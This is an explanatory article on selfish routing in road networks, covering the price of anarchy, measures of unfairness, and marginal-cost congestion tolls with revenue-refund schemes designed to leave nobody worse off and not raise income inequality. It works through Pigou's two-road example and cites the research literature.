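# Tolls, artificial currencies and karma schemes for fair and efficient use of congested roads

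## Why drivers' own choices waste time, and ways to measure a fair share

Road congestion is the slowing of traffic when more vehicles use a road than it can carry at full speed. Cities fight it with new roads, public transport and limits on who may drive when. Economists, engineers and computer scientists have also proposed schemes that change how drivers choose their routes. Tolls charge money for using a busy road. Travel credits are allowances that people spend on tolls. Artificial currencies cannot be bought with money or used outside the scheme. One of them, karma, passes from people who take scarce road space to people who give it up, and keeps circulating.

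Drivers pick the quickest route for their own trip and ignore the delay they cause others, so total travel time is higher than it needs to be. Tolls, artificial currencies and karma schemes all try to reduce this waste. But a traffic pattern with less total delay usually puts some people on slower roads, so each scheme needs a rule for deciding who takes them.

### Two roads and one hour

Researchers study the problem with a congestion game, a model in which each person chooses among shared resources that get worse as more people use them. The economist Robert Rosenthal introduced the general form in 1973. In traffic, the resources are roads, and travel time rises with the number of drivers. A user equilibrium is a traffic pattern in which no driver can shorten their trip by changing only their own route. It is also called a Wardrop equilibrium, after the traffic researcher who stated the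 principle in 1952, or a Nash equilibrium. The system optimum is the pattern with the lowest total travel time over all drivers. The price of anarchy is the total travel time at the worst equilibrium divided by the total at the system optimum. A value of 1 means that selfish choices waste no time.

The simplest example goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920. One unit of drivers (say, a thousand cars) wants to get from one town to another, and each driver can choose between two roads. The fixed road always takes one hour. The variable road takes x hours when a share x of the drivers uses it, so it takes no time when empty and an hour when everyone is on it. Since the variable road never takes longer than the fixed one, no driver has a reason to avoid it, so they all take it and spend an hour.

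Now suppose a planner puts only a share x there. The average time is

$$x \cdot x + (1-x)\cdot 1 = 1 - x + x^2,$$

which is smallest at x = 1/2, where it equals 3/4 of an hour. The price of anarchy is 1 divided by 3/4, or 4/3. No driver can fix this alone. Someone who moves to the fixed road still spends an hour, and the benefit goes to the people who stayed behind.

For a general network, write $x_e$ for the traffic on road e and $c_e(x_e)$ for the time that road then takes. A route's time $c_p$ is the sum over its roads. With very many drivers, each too small to affect the traffic, a pattern is a user equilibrium if every route p that carries traffic satisfies $c_p \le c_q$ for every other route q between the same two places. The system optimum minimises

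$$C = \sum_e x_e\, c_e(x_e).$$

One more car on road e adds $c_e(x_e) + x_e c_e'(x_e)$ to this total. The first term is the added driver's own travel time, and the second is the extra delay for everyone already on the road. Drivers experience only the first, and a marginal-cost toll charges them for the second. On the variable road the sum is 2x, which equals the fixed road's one hour when x = 1/2.

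When the number of drivers is finite, each one affects travel times. If $n_e$ cars use road e, a driver considering a move there must count $n_e + 1$ cars, and a pattern is an equilibrium if no driver would gain by moving after allowing for this. Suppose there are ten drivers and the variable road takes k/10 hours when k of them use it. One equilibrium has all ten on the variable road, for a total of 10 hours. Another has nine there and one on the other road, for a total of 9.1 hours. The tenth driver has no reason to move, because joining the variable road would raise its time from 0.9 hours to one hour. The optimum is five on each road, for a total of 7.5 hours. The definition uses the worst equilibrium because equilibria can have different totals. With very many small drivers, all equilibria have the same total travel time, so it doesn't matter which is used.

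### How much time selfish routing wastes

Pigou's two-road example is the worst case when travel times are linear, meaning that each road takes a fixed time plus an amount proportional to its traffic. Roughgarden and Tardos (2001) proved in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* that the price of anarchy is then at most 4/3 on any network. Their proof adds the drivers in two halves. Halving the equilibrium traffic on every road gives the best possible routing for the first half, with a total travel time at least a quarter of the equilibrium total. Each driver in the second half then adds at least as much to the total as an equilibrium trip takes, so together they add at least half of the equilibrium total. The optimum is therefore at least three quarters of the equilibrium total. In Pigou's example, the two halves add exactly 1/4 and 1/2.

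The 4/3 limit depends on delays growing linearly with traffic. If the variable road takes $x^p$ hours, everyone still takes it and spends an hour, while the optimal average falls towards zero as p grows. At p = 4, a common exponent in road engineering, the optimum is about 0.47 hours and the ratio about 2.15. Roughgarden and Tardos found a different limit that holds for any delays that never fall as traffic grows. Under it, the total travel time at equilibrium is at most the total for twice as much traffic routed optimally.

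For a finite number of drivers, the linear bound is weaker. According to *The Price of Anarchy for Selfish Ring Routing is Two* (2012), two teams independently proved in 2005 that the ratio is at most 2.5.

These are worst cases, and they depend on a particular amount of traffic. If T units of drivers use the two roads instead of one unit, the equilibrium and the optimum coincide up to T = 1/2, because even the optimum uses only the variable road. The price of anarchy then climbs to 4/3 at T = 1 and falls as T/(T − 1/4), so at ten units it is about 1.03. Colini-Baldeschi, Cominetti and colleagues (2017), in *When is selfish routing bad?*, showed that for polynomial delays it tends to 1 in very light and very heavy traffic, whatever the network. They also built a three-road network with oddly oscillating delays in which it does not. On a standard model of the roads of Sioux Falls, South Dakota,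 the price of anarchy was about 1.005 at the median traffic level. Wu, Möhring and Xu (2018), in *Selfishness need not be bad*, extended the heavy-traffic result to any pattern of growth in demand between different places.

A ratio near 1 does not necessarily mean that little time is wasted. In the two-road example, drivers waste the same quarter-unit of hours at T = 1 and at T = 10, and the ratio is closer to 1 at T = 10 only because the total time is larger.

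An earlier paper with nearly the same title, *Selfishness need not be bad* (Wu, Möhring and Chen, 2017), computed a price of anarchy of almost 1 for the area inside Beijing's second ring road and concluded that congestion pricing could not reduce total travel time there unless demand fell. That condition is important because the model fixes the number of trips and predicts only which routes people take, whereas a real charge may also lead people to travel at another hour, take the train or stay at home.

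The loss in the middle range of demand is not negligible either. Hoffmann, Bujak and colleagues (2025), in *Wardropian Cycles make traffic assignment both optimal and fair*, cite an estimate that it could reach 30 percent in modern networks. Wang, Shao and Wu (2026), in *Regularity of the Price of Anarchy in Routing Games*, describe this range as still under active study. They proved that with linear delays the ratio peaks at demand levels where the set of routes in use changes. The two-road example fits this result, since its ratio peaks at T = 1, where selfish drivers are about to start using the fixed road.

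### The optimum is unequal

At the two-road optimum, half the drivers spend half an hour and the other half spend a full hour. Everyone spends an hour at the equilibrium, so this is a Pareto improvement, meaning that some people gain and nobody loses. It is still a lot to ask of the slow half, who gain nothing and could each save almost half an hour by switching roads.

In other networks, the drivers on the slow road are worse off than at equilibrium. Roughgarden's *How Unfair is Optimal Routing?* changes one number in the example, so that the fixed road takes 1.8 hours. At equilibrium everyone still spends an hour on the variable road. The optimum moves a tenth of the drivers to the fixed road, which adds 48 minutes to their trip, so that the other nine tenths can save six minutes each. The average travel time falls by one percent.

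To say how unfair a pattern is, one has to choose what to compare a slow driver with. Jahn, Möhring and colleagues (2002), in *System-Optimal Routing of Traffic Flows with User Constraints in Networks with Congestion*, set out four comparisons, each between people who travel between the same two places:

- Loaded unfairness is the slowest driver's time divided by the fastest driver's time.
- User-equilibrium unfairness is the slowest driver's time divided by the time everyone would take at the user equilibrium.
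- Free-flow unfairness is the slowest driver's time divided by the quickest possible time on empty roads.
- Normal unfairness is the length of the longest route in use divided by the length of the shortest route, where "length" is any yardstick that does not depend on current traffic, such as distance.

All four look at the worst-off driver. Su, Alanqary and colleagues (2026), in *Average Unfairness in Routing Games*, proposed a measure that takes in everybody. Average unfairness is the mean travel time divided by the fastest driver's time,

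$$U^A = \frac{C}{r\,\ell_{\min}},$$

where r is the amount of traffic between the two places and $\ell_{\min}$ is the time on the fastest route in use. With several pairs of places, the largest value counts. The two-road optimum scores 3/4 divided by 1/2, or 1.5.

The choice of measure makes a real difference, as a change in the fixed road's time shows:

| Time on the fixed road | Share of drivers on it at the optimum | Price of anarchy | Loaded unfairness | User-equilibrium unfairness | Average unfairness |
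|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 hours | 95% | 1.03 | 2 | 1 | 1.95 |
| 1 hour | 50% | 1.33 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1.8 hours | 10% | 1.01 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.1 |

Loaded unfairness is 2 in every row, whether nearly all drivers are on the slow road or only a few. Average unfairness does depend on how many drivers take the slow road, but it is lowest in the last row, the only case where the optimum makes anybody worse off than before. Only the comparison with the equilibrium shows this. Su and colleagues proved that there is no general ordering between those two measures, and the rows illustrate why.

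What the measures do share is a ceiling. For the optimum, all three in the table have the same tight bound, which Su and colleagues call the steepness of the delays: the largest possible value of

$$\frac{c(x) + x\,c'(x)}{c(x)}.$$

The steepness is 2 for linear delays and n + 1 for polynomials of degree n, so it is 5 for the fourth-power formula usually used in road models. At the optimum, no route in use has a higher marginal cost than the fastest one, because otherwise moving a car to the fastest route would reduce total travel time. The marginal cost of the fastest route is at most the steepness times its travel time, and no driver's time exceeds the marginal cost of that driver's route. So no driver's time exceeds the steepness times the fastest driver's time, and the average time doesn't either. Loaded unfairness reaches the bound of 2 in the two-road example. Average unfairness only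 approaches it as the fixed road's time shrinks towards zero, because the average always includes some fast drivers.

### Trading a little time for fairness

If the optimum is too unequal and the equilibrium too wasteful, a planner can look for something in between. The constrained system optimum is the pattern with the lowest total time among those whose unfairness stays under a limit:

$$\min C \quad \text{subject to} \quad U \le 1 + \beta.$$

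Jahn and colleagues introduced it for in-car route guidance, reasoning that drivers ignore advice that is plainly bad for them. They limited normal unfairness because loaded unfairness is difficult to control directly. Their method therefore excludes routes that are too long by a measure set in advance.

In the two-road example with a limit of 1.25, loaded unfairness requires at least 80 percent of drivers to stay on the variable road, and the average time is 0.84 hours. Average unfairness requires only about 61 percent, and the average time is 0.76 hours, very close to the optimum. Su and colleagues proved that the averaged limit never does worse than the loaded one and always does strictly better on parallel roads, unless the loaded limit already permits the optimum. In their tests on four road networks, it did better at every point but one. Part of this advantage arises because a limit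 of 1.25 is looser when it applies to an average. In this example, it lets the slow drivers take 64 percent longer than the fast ones. Gollapudi, Kollias and colleagues, in *Fairness and Optimality in Routing*, study when almost fair and near-optimal routings exist for a finite number of drivers.

### Fair between whom

All of these measures compare routes on a single day, and none of them shows whether a scheme treats rich and poor people alike. The two-road optimum scores 2, 1 and 1.5 whether the drivers on the fast road are surgeons or cleaners. A toll that sorts drivers by what they can pay may produce the same traffic and the same unfairness scores as a lottery, but with a very different mix of people on the slow road.

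When drivers take turns on the slower routes, inequality between them can fall a great deal without any change in the traffic. Su and colleagues give an example with two copies of the two-road network, one after the other. Loaded unfairness is 2 if the same drivers take the fixed road both times but 1 if the drivers swap in the middle, and every road carries the same traffic either way. Hoffmann and colleagues apply the same idea to successive days. In their illustration, three drivers each take five minutes when left to themselves. Coordination cuts the average to four minutes, but one driver takes six while the other two take three. They therefore take turns, and after three days everyone has averaged four. Hoffmann and colleagues prove that such a cycle always exists. In a simulation of Barcelona, the cycles removed 670 vehicle-hours of waste. Their median length was 11 days, although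 5 percent ran beyond 90 days. A driver could still gain by cheating on a slow day, but Hoffmann and colleagues answer that everybody can gain from the scheme over time and that operators could expel repeat offenders.

Taking turns does not account for most people minding delay more on some days than on others. Urgency is how much a person minds delay on a given day, relative to their other days. A person's value of time is the amount of money they would pay to save an hour of travel.

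Suppose half the drivers value an hour at 40 dollars and half at 10. At the two-road optimum, lost time costs an average of 15 dollars per driver if the 40-dollar half gets the fast road, and 22.50 if the 10-dollar half does. This measure favors giving the fast road to the people who would pay most, but willingness to pay depends on how much money people have. A well-paid driver with little to do may offer 40 dollars to save an hour, while a cleaner who is late for a shift needs that hour far more but can bid only 10.

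Urgency avoids that comparison because it involves only one person's Monday and Tuesday. Suppose that each day one of two drivers gets a half-hour trip and the other an hour-long one. One is in a hurry on Monday and the other on Tuesday, and a minute of travel counts triple on the urgent day. If each gets the shorter trip on their urgent day, each has a weighted travel time of 2.5 hours over the two days. If each gets it on the other day, the weighted time is 3.5 hours, although their actual driving times are unchanged and still equal. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that their cycles disregard urgency. They note that karma does respond to it, but whether a karma scheme also reaches the system optimum depends on tuning its rules to the people who use it.

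## A toll equal to the delay each driver causes, and the refund of its revenue

Tolls are the oldest proposed solution to selfish routing. Economists usually trace them to the few lines in which Pigou introduced the two roads, although he wrote those lines for another purpose.

### From Pigou's carts to whole networks

Pigou made the case for taxing a congested road in 1920, in the first edition of *The Economics of Welfare*. He imagined carts spreading over two roads until driving was equally troublesome on both, and supposed that moving a few carts from the first road to the second would greatly ease the first and hardly slow the second. He wrote that "a rightly chosen measure of differential taxation" against the first road would then improve on the drivers' own choices. He gave no numbers or formula.

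According to *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls* (McDonald, 2013), Pigou meant the passage as a point about competitive industries rather than traffic. He wanted to show that such an industry, if it has diminishing returns, grows too large unless the state taxes it, even when it does no harm that the market fails to price. The economist Frank Knight criticized the example in 1924, arguing that a private firm that owned the busy road would charge drivers the efficient toll, making a tax unnecessary. Pigou dropped the road example from his second edition that year and never put it back.

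The example survived because a widely used 1952 anthology reprinted Knight's article, which a generation of graduate students then read. In 1954 Alan Walters used it to discuss road tolls, apparently the first transport economist to do so. Martin Beckmann, C. B. McGuire and Christopher Winsten followed in 1956 with *Studies in the Economics of Transportation*, which treats whole networks. *The Economics of Welfare* gave the subject only a few lines, but according to *The Transition from Pigou's Ideas on Road Pricing to Their Application* (2020), those lines later drew economists including Milton Friedman, James Buchanan and Robert Solow into the argument.

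### Load times slope

A marginal-cost toll charges each driver for the delay to everyone else, which is the load on the road times the slope of its delay function, with the traffic at its system-optimal level $x_e^*$:

$$\tau_e = x_e^*\, c_e'(x_e^*).$$

With a thousand cars in the two-road example, each car on the variable road adds 3.6 seconds to every trip there. At the optimum, 500 cars use that road, so an extra car delays the others by a total of 500 times 3.6 seconds, or half an hour. The toll is therefore worth half an hour of travel, which is 10 dollars for a driver who would pay 20 dollars to save an hour.

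To see why the toll makes drivers choose the optimum, start from the optimum and move a tiny amount of traffic, ε, from a route p that carries drivers to another route q between the same two places. Total travel time changes by ε(m_q − m_p), where

$$m_p = \sum_{e \in p} \left[ c_e(x_e^*) + x_e^*\, c_e'(x_e^*) \right]$$

is the marginal cost of route p. No such move can lower the total, because the total is already as low as it can be. Hence m_p ≤ m_q for every route p that carries traffic and every alternative q.

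When the toll is charged on every road, a driver on route p spends time equal to the sum of the first terms and pays tolls equal to the sum of the second terms, for a total of m_p. The inequality m_p ≤ m_q then means that no driver on p can lower their time plus toll by switching to q. This is the condition for a user equilibrium, with time plus toll in place of time alone.

One gap remains, since the tolled network might have other equilibria as well. Beckmann and his coauthors found that equilibrium traffic minimises a single expression, which with tolls becomes

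$$\sum_e \int_0^{x_e} \left( c_e(s) + \tau_e \right) ds.$$

When every road slows down as traffic grows, the optimal road loads are the only ones that minimise this expression. In the two-road example, with a toll τ on the variable road, the expression is x²/2 + τx + (1 − x). It is lowest at x = 1 − τ, so a toll of one half puts half the drivers on each road.

The toll must be calculated from the traffic at the optimum, not the traffic before the toll. When all thousand cars use the variable road, an extra car adds a full hour to the others' combined travel time. A toll worth an hour would empty the road, and the average trip would again take an hour.

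### Where the gain goes

Drivers on the variable road now spend half an hour travelling and pay a toll worth another half hour, while those on the fixed road spend an hour and pay no toll. Every driver's time plus toll is still one hour, as before, although the average trip is a quarter of an hour shorter. Since half the drivers pay the toll, the revenue per driver is also worth a quarter of an hour, so the whole gain goes to the authority as revenue. If the authority keeps the money, no driver is better off. If it returns an equal share to everyone, each driver's time plus toll, minus the refund, falls to three quarters of an hour.

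The same holds for any toll τ between zero and one. The average time is 1 − τ + τ² and the revenue per head is τ − τ², which add up to one hour. Revenue is highest when average time is lowest, at τ = 1/2. This is Knight's point that a private owner would choose the efficient toll to earn the most money. This result depends on the other road taking an hour however many drivers use it. If that road slowed down too, drivers would pay more to avoid it, and the owner would set the toll above the efficient level.

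The refund matters even more when the optimum saves little time. In Roughgarden's version, the fixed road takes 1.8 hours and the optimum puts nine tenths of the drivers on the variable road. The marginal-cost toll is then worth 0.9 hours, and every driver's time plus toll rises from 1 hour to 1.8. The toll raises 0.81 hours per driver, and refunding it equally brings each driver's total down to 0.99. The scheme therefore collects and refunds 81 times as much value as it saves. Drivers who see the toll but not the refund would have good reason to object.

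### Two groups who value time differently

So far every driver has valued time equally. Suppose instead that half the drivers would pay 3 to save an hour (the high group) and half would pay 1 (the low group), in any unit of money. The fixed road still takes an hour. Without a toll everyone takes the variable road, and the trip costs each high-group driver 3 and each low-group driver 1.

A toll of τ on the variable road gives the optimal split if the high group uses that road and the low group stays off it. The variable road then takes half an hour. A high-group driver pays the toll if 1.5 + τ is at most 3, the high group's cost on the fixed road. A low-group driver takes the fixed road if 0.5 + τ is at least 1, the low group's cost there. Any toll from 0.5 to 1.5 meets both conditions and puts the high group on the fast road every day.

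Traffic is the same at every toll in that range. The average trip takes three quarters of an hour, and the average cost of lost time falls from 2 to 1.25. This is the lowest possible average, because the drivers who value time most are the ones who save it. But each group's cost depends heavily on the toll. With an equal refund per head, a toll of 0.5 leaves the high group with a cost of 1.75 and the low group with 0.75, while a toll of 1.5 leaves them with 2.25 and 0.25. Both groups gain in either case, so both tolls are strong Pareto improvements. Each increase of 0.1 in the toll transfers 0.05 from every high-group driver to every low-group driver.

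Efficiency therefore determines who drives where, but not who gets the benefit. One driver from each group gain 1.5 in total, and the toll and refund can divide that sum in any way. If the authority keeps the revenue, a toll of 0.5 gives the high group a gain of 1 and the low group nothing, and a toll of 1.5 gives neither group anything.

The marginal-cost formula gives a single toll. *When Efficiency meets Equity in Congestion Pricing and Revenue Refunding Schemes* (Jalota, Solovey and colleagues, 2021) defines it, for drivers with mixed values of time, as load times slope times the average value of time on that road. Here the toll is 0.5 × 1 × 3 = 1.5, the top of the range. With an equal refund, it is also the toll that helps the low group most.

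Money compensates the low group for taking the slow road, but at every toll in the range they still take it on every ordinary day. Low-group drivers can pay for the fast road when they are in a hurry, but at a toll of 1.5 this is worthwhile only if an hour is worth at least three times as much to them as usual. High-group drivers pay the same toll even on days when nothing is urgent.

### Refunds that leave nobody worse off

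An equal refund worked for both groups in this example, and the reason applies to any network in which everyone travels between the same two places. Suppose a driver picks a route at random, with odds equal to each route's share of the traffic. On average, this driver spends the average travel time and pays the average toll, which the refund returns. The driver's net cost is then the average travel time multiplied by their value of time. Real drivers choose the route that suits them best, so they do at least as well. If the toll has reduced the average travel time, everyone gains, whatever their value of time. Jalota and colleagues credit Jonas Eliasson with showing in 2001 that a toll with equal refunds can make everyone better off.

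The lottery gives an upper limit on cost of 3 × 0.75 = 2.25 for the high group and 1 × 0.75 = 0.75 for the low group. The high group reaches its limit at a toll of 1.5, and the low group at a toll of 0.5.

The reasoning fails if the average trip gets longer, which can happen even when the total cost of lost time falls. Suppose the fixed road again takes 1.8 hours, with the same two groups. The pattern with the lowest money cost still puts the whole low group on the slow road, because the high group's time counts for three times as much. The average cost falls from 2 to 1.65, but the average trip lengthens from 1 hour to 1.15 hours. With the marginal-cost toll of 1.5 and an equal refund of 0.75, the high group's cost drops from 3 to 2.25. The low group's cost rises from 1 to 1.05, because its extra 48 minutes on the road cost slightly more than the refund.

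A refund that differs between groups solves this. Guo and Yang (2010), in *Pareto-improving congestion pricing and revenue refunding with multiple user classes*, proved that refunds which leave nobody worse off exist if and only if the toll reduces the total cost of travel, with each person's time valued at their own rate. Because all the toll revenue is refunded, drivers' net costs add up to the cost of their time alone. If that total has fallen, there is enough money to compensate everyone with some left over, but if it has risen, somebody must lose. In the example, the authority would pay each low-group driver 1.15 and each high-group driver 0.35, leaving every driver 0.35 better off than before the toll.

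Such refunds require the authority to know how much each driver values time. Guo and Yang therefore also studied refunds that are the same for everyone making a given trip. They found a condition that guarantees nobody loses. A planner can check it by measuring only the average toll and the average travel time for each pair of places.

When that condition fails, a toll may not be able to pay for its own refunds and leave nobody worse off. In *Existence of self-financing and Pareto-improving congestion pricing*, Nie and Liu (2010) proved that a toll can always do this when values of time in the population follow certain families of distributions, including the uniform one, in which all values within a range are equally common. With other distributions, the scheme may need an outside subsidy even if the authority returns every cent. Guo and Yang's theorem avoids this limit only because their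 refunds can vary with the value of time.

### Refunds and wealth inequality

A scheme can make everyone better off and still widen the gap between rich and poor, if the rich gain more. Jalota and colleagues designed refunds to prevent both problems. In their model each group g has a value of time $v_g$, an income, a starting point and a destination. Everyone pays the same toll on a given road. Each member of group g receives a refund $r_g$ that does not depend on the route taken, and the refunds add up to the toll revenue. A trip on route p costs

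$$\mu_g = \sum_{e \in p} \left( v_g\, c_e + \tau_e \right) - r_g.$$

Income after the trip is income before it minus β times this cost, where the small number β represents how much travel matters to a person's overall well-being. They allow any measure of income inequality that stays the same when all incomes grow by the same percentage and does not rise when everyone receives the same sum. The Gini coefficient, which is zero when all incomes are equal and increases as they spread apart, has both properties.

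Their refund has two parts. Write $\mu_g(\tau)$ for the cost with the toll but before any refund, $\mu_g(0)$ for the cost without a toll, $C_\tau$ and $C_0$ for the total cost of everyone's time in the two cases, and D for the number of drivers. Then

$$r_g = \mu_g(\tau) - \mu_g(0) + \frac{C_0 - C_\tau}{D}.$$

The difference between the first two terms puts each group back where it was before the toll, and the fraction shares out the savings equally. This formula can be used with any toll that does not raise the total cost of time. Nobody loses, because the last term is never negative. The toll and refund do not increase inequality, because everyone gains the same sum, which is a larger share of a small income than of a large one.

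In the two-group example, the formula gives the same final costs, 2.25 and 0.25, for every toll in the range. At a toll of 1.5, every driver receives 0.75. At a toll of 0.5, each low-group driver receives 0.75 and each high-group driver pays another 0.25 on top of the toll, since the model allows negative refunds.

To see the effect on inequality, suppose both groups work eight hours a day, value an hour at their hourly wage, and make this one trip (with β equal to one). The high group then earns 24 a day and the low group 8.

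| Scheme | High group's income after the trip | Low group's income after the trip | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trip | 24 | 8 | 0.250 |
| No toll | 21 | 7 | 0.250 |
| Toll of 0.5, no refund | 22 | 7 | 0.259 |
| Toll of 0.5, equal refund | 22.25 | 7.25 | 0.254 |
| Toll of 1.5, equal refund | 21.75 | 7.75 | 0.237 |
| Toll of 1.5, all revenue to the low group | 21 | 8.5 | 0.212 |

Without a refund, a toll of 0.5 increases inequality. This agrees with a 2019 theorem by Kurtulus Gemici, Elias Koutsoupias and colleagues. When everyone travels between the same places and values time in proportion to income, tolls without refunds can only make incomes more unequal, because the same toll takes a larger share of a smaller income. Jalota and colleagues set out to reverse this result. An equal refund at the lower toll makes both groups better off but still leaves the Gini coefficient above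 its starting value. With the formula, inequality does not rise. For the special case the theorem covers, Jalota and colleagues prove a stronger result, that inequality ends up no higher than before anybody traveled.

The last row gives the most equal outcome the authority can reach without making the high group worse off than before the toll. Jalota and colleagues show that, when inequality is measured by the Gini coefficient, the best way to share out the savings is to pay the poorest group until its income reaches that of the next poorest, then raise both together, and so on until the money runs out.

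Their main theorem is that, among schemes that leave nobody worse off, at least one has both the lowest total cost of time and the lowest inequality. Suppose toll A reduces the total cost of time more than toll B. Refunds under A can then give every driver the same net gain as under B and divide the extra savings equally, which cannot raise inequality. The tolls that minimize the total cost of time therefore also allow the most equal incomes. The result contradicts the common view that efficiency and equality conflict, but it depends on the requirement that nobody be worse off and on how the model measures cost. A planner willing to make rich drivers worse off could reduce inequality further, and the total cost of time counts a rich driver's hour for more than a poor driver's.

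The tolls and refunds in the theorem also do not remove inequality that comes from the roads themselves. Jalota and colleagues give a case in which rich drivers have their own half-hour road, while poor drivers face the two-road example. Without tolls, the poor lose an hour's pay and the rich lose half an hour's. The best toll and refund on the two roads cuts the loss of the poor to three quarters of an hour's pay. The planner cannot take anything from the rich without making them worse off, so the poor always lose a larger share of their income by traveling than the rich.

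Drivers who understood the refund might try to increase it by changing their routes. One driver cannot do this alone, because a single car does not change the revenue, but a whole income group acting together sometimes can. Jalota and colleagues construct a case with two roads and three income groups in which the middle group gains by moving together to the tolled road, because the move raises toll revenue by half and the group receives part of the increase. Under the optimal scheme, no group gains from such a move, provided that each group's share of the savings never rises when total cost does. Any move away from the optimum then leaves smaller savings to divide.

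Their computer experiments used four small networks with linear delays. In one version the planner knew every group's income and value of time. In the other the planner knew only averages and paid the same refund to everyone making the same trip. The table gives the percentage fall in the total cost of time and in the Gini coefficient, compared with no toll.

| Network | Fall in cost, groups known | Fall in cost, only averages known | Fall in Gini, groups known | Fall in Gini, only averages known |
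|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two roads | 5.11% | 5.10% | 0.036% | 0.030% |
| Four parallel roads | 4.13% | 4.12% | 0.017% | 0.013% |
| Series-parallel network | 4.88% | 4.83% | 0.061% | 0.055% |
| Grid, values of time similar | 0.99% | 0.98% | 0.011% | 0.007% |
| Grid, values of time more varied | 1.48% | 1.31% | 0.016% | 0.007% |
| Grid, values of time very varied | 2.34% | 1.68% | 0.025% | 0.007% |

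Working from averages loses almost none of the savings when people are alike and more than a quarter of them when people are very different. The effects on inequality are tiny, as one would expect if the cost of a trip is small relative to a person's income. On the grid, where two groups of trips differ in length, the Gini coefficient after the best tolls and refunds was still 0.17 to 0.22 percent higher than before anyone traveled. The tolls and refunds removed at most about a tenth of the inequality that traveling had added.

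### Objections and replies

Group refunds require personal information that people have a reason to misreport. In the two-group example with a toll of 0.5, low-group drivers receive 0.75 and high-group drivers pay 0.25, so high-group drivers would gain by claiming to be in the low group. Jalota and colleagues accept this and describe their results as the theoretical limit of what a fully informed planner could achieve. *An Equitable Approach to Reducing Traffic Through Congestion Pricing* (2021), an article by Stanford HAI, reports how they would narrow the gap in practice. A city would try out different prices, collect data on how people respond, and use machine learning to estimate how travelers there trade time against money. These estimates describe group averages, so refunds based on them could still leave some drivers worse off. Setting the right toll is also harder when the planner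 does not know who the drivers are.

The models above hold the number of trips fixed, but tolls and refunds can also change how many people drive. If the authority refunds only drivers, a trip in the two-road example costs three quarters of an hour instead of an hour, which may attract people who used to stay at home. The authority can avoid this by paying a fixed group, such as all residents, whether they drive or not. Choosing to drive then costs an hour, as it did before the toll, but drivers share the revenue with people who never paid it. With one non-driver for every driver, each person gets a refund worth an eighth of an hour, and drivers still gain. In the example where the fixed road takes 1.8 hours, the same split would leave drivers with a cost of about 1.4 hours, compared with one hour before the toll.

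Guo and Yang (2014), in *Pareto-Improving Congestion Pricing and Revenue Refunding with Elastic Demand*, extended their earlier work to people who change how much they travel, and suggested that a city could pay the refunds as travel credits. Slower adjustments, such as moving home, are harder to include. *A Price to Enter* (2025) studies how people sorted themselves across New York's housing market in anticipation of the city's charge, and cites modeling work in which tolls reshape a city to the benefit of higher-income commuters while others bear more of the burden. A refund for car trips does not account for the loss to someone whose rent rises because they live near an untolled train line.

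Running the scheme uses up some of the revenue, and the more time the toll saves, the higher these costs can be before drivers lose out. In the basic two-road example, drivers gain from any refund, since their time plus toll has not risen. In the 1.8-hour version, refunding the full 0.81 hours per head leaves each driver only 0.01 hours better off, so collection costs of a little over one percent of revenue would leave every driver worse off than before. In a city with mild congestion, even a toll exactly equal to the delay each driver causes could therefore harm drivers.

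Marginal-cost tolls are also complicated, because they differ from road to road and change with the traffic. *Simple vs. Optimal Congestion Pricing* (2026) notes that tolls that vary fully with traffic remain largely infeasible, and that most working systems charge simple and often constant prices. Refunds can still work with simple tolls, because Guo and Yang's theorem and the refund formula of Jalota and colleagues both apply to any toll that lowers the total cost of time. A simple toll produces smaller savings to share out, but it can still leave nobody worse off.

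The most serious objection is that governments often want the revenue for something else. Lindsey's survey, *Do Economists Reach A Conclusion on Road Pricing?* (2006), finds a strong consensus in favor of pricing scarce road space but much disagreement about how to use the money and whether to compensate the people who lose. New York earmarks its revenue for public transport, and private firms that run toll roads keep theirs. Jalota and colleagues warn that if a government introduces the tolls but fails to pay the refunds, low-income drivers will face higher costs, longer trips or both, and could reasonably say that the system does not work. In the example with two groups and a fixed road of 1.8 hours, the low group's cost would rise from 1 to 1.8 without refunds, while the high group's would stay at 3.

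Spending on public transport can work as a refund if it reaches the right people. Only the difference in price between two options affects which one people choose, so in the two-road example a planner could charge a quarter of an hour on the variable road and pay a quarter of an hour to everyone on the fixed road. Traffic would be optimal, and each driver's cost would be three quarters of an hour without a separate refund. Liu, Guo and Yang (2009), in *Pareto-improving and revenue-neutral congestion pricing schemes in two-mode traffic networks*, proposed this for a city with cars and public transport, where drivers pay a toll and passengers receive a payment. They showed that if values of time are spread uniformly, then for any shift from cars to public transport that reduces total travel time, some scheme of this kind leaves nobody worse off. The payment goes to those who take the slower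 option, so people who must drive and cannot afford the toll get nothing from it.

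## Tolls set without knowing who the drivers are

A city charges every driver on a road the same toll and rarely knows how much each would pay to save an hour. The marginal-cost toll depends on those amounts, because 10 dollars is worth half an hour to one driver and two hours to another. How well a toll can work therefore depends on what the city does know about the drivers.

### One price for drivers who differ

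In the two-road example, the authority can set the right toll if it knows how values of time are spread across the population, even if it doesn't know each driver's value. At the optimum, half the drivers leave the variable road, and those who value time least leave first. The variable road is then half an hour faster, so the right toll is the amount the median driver would pay to save half an hour.

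*Pricing Network Edges for Heterogeneous Selfish Users* (Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden, 2002) proved that tolls like this exist on every network where all drivers share an origin and a destination. The proof assumes that each driver is too small to affect the traffic, that delays never fall as traffic grows, and that everyone minds paying at least a little. The last condition is necessary because if 60 percent of drivers ignored tolls, no toll could bring the variable road down to half the traffic.

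Their proof imagines an authority that adjusts its tolls by comparing the traffic $x_e$ on each road with the optimal traffic $x_e^*$:

$$\tau_e \;\to\; \tau_e + \frac{x_e}{x_e^*} - 1.$$

The toll rises on roads that are too full and falls on roads that are too empty, staying between zero and a fixed cap. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some set of tolls stays unchanged under this rule. With those tolls, each road has its optimal traffic, is too full with its toll at the cap, or is too empty with a toll of zero. Cole and colleagues show that the last two cases cannot occur if the cap is high enough, because drivers would be paying the maximum toll while toll-free roads had room.

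This proves that the tolls exist but does not show how to find them. If there are finitely many types of driver and delays are convex (each extra car adds at least as much delay as the one before), the optimal tolls are the solutions to a list of linear inequalities. A computer can solve these quickly and pick, for example, the tolls that collect the least money from drivers.

In 2004, Fleischer, Jain and Mahdian, and separately Karakostas and Kolliopoulos, extended the result to networks where people travel between many different places. According to *Can Taxes Improve Congestion on All Networks?* (Brown and Marden, 2019), the authority must know exactly the network, the number of trips and the drivers' sensitivity to tolls. It can then calculate a fixed charge for each road that produces the optimum.

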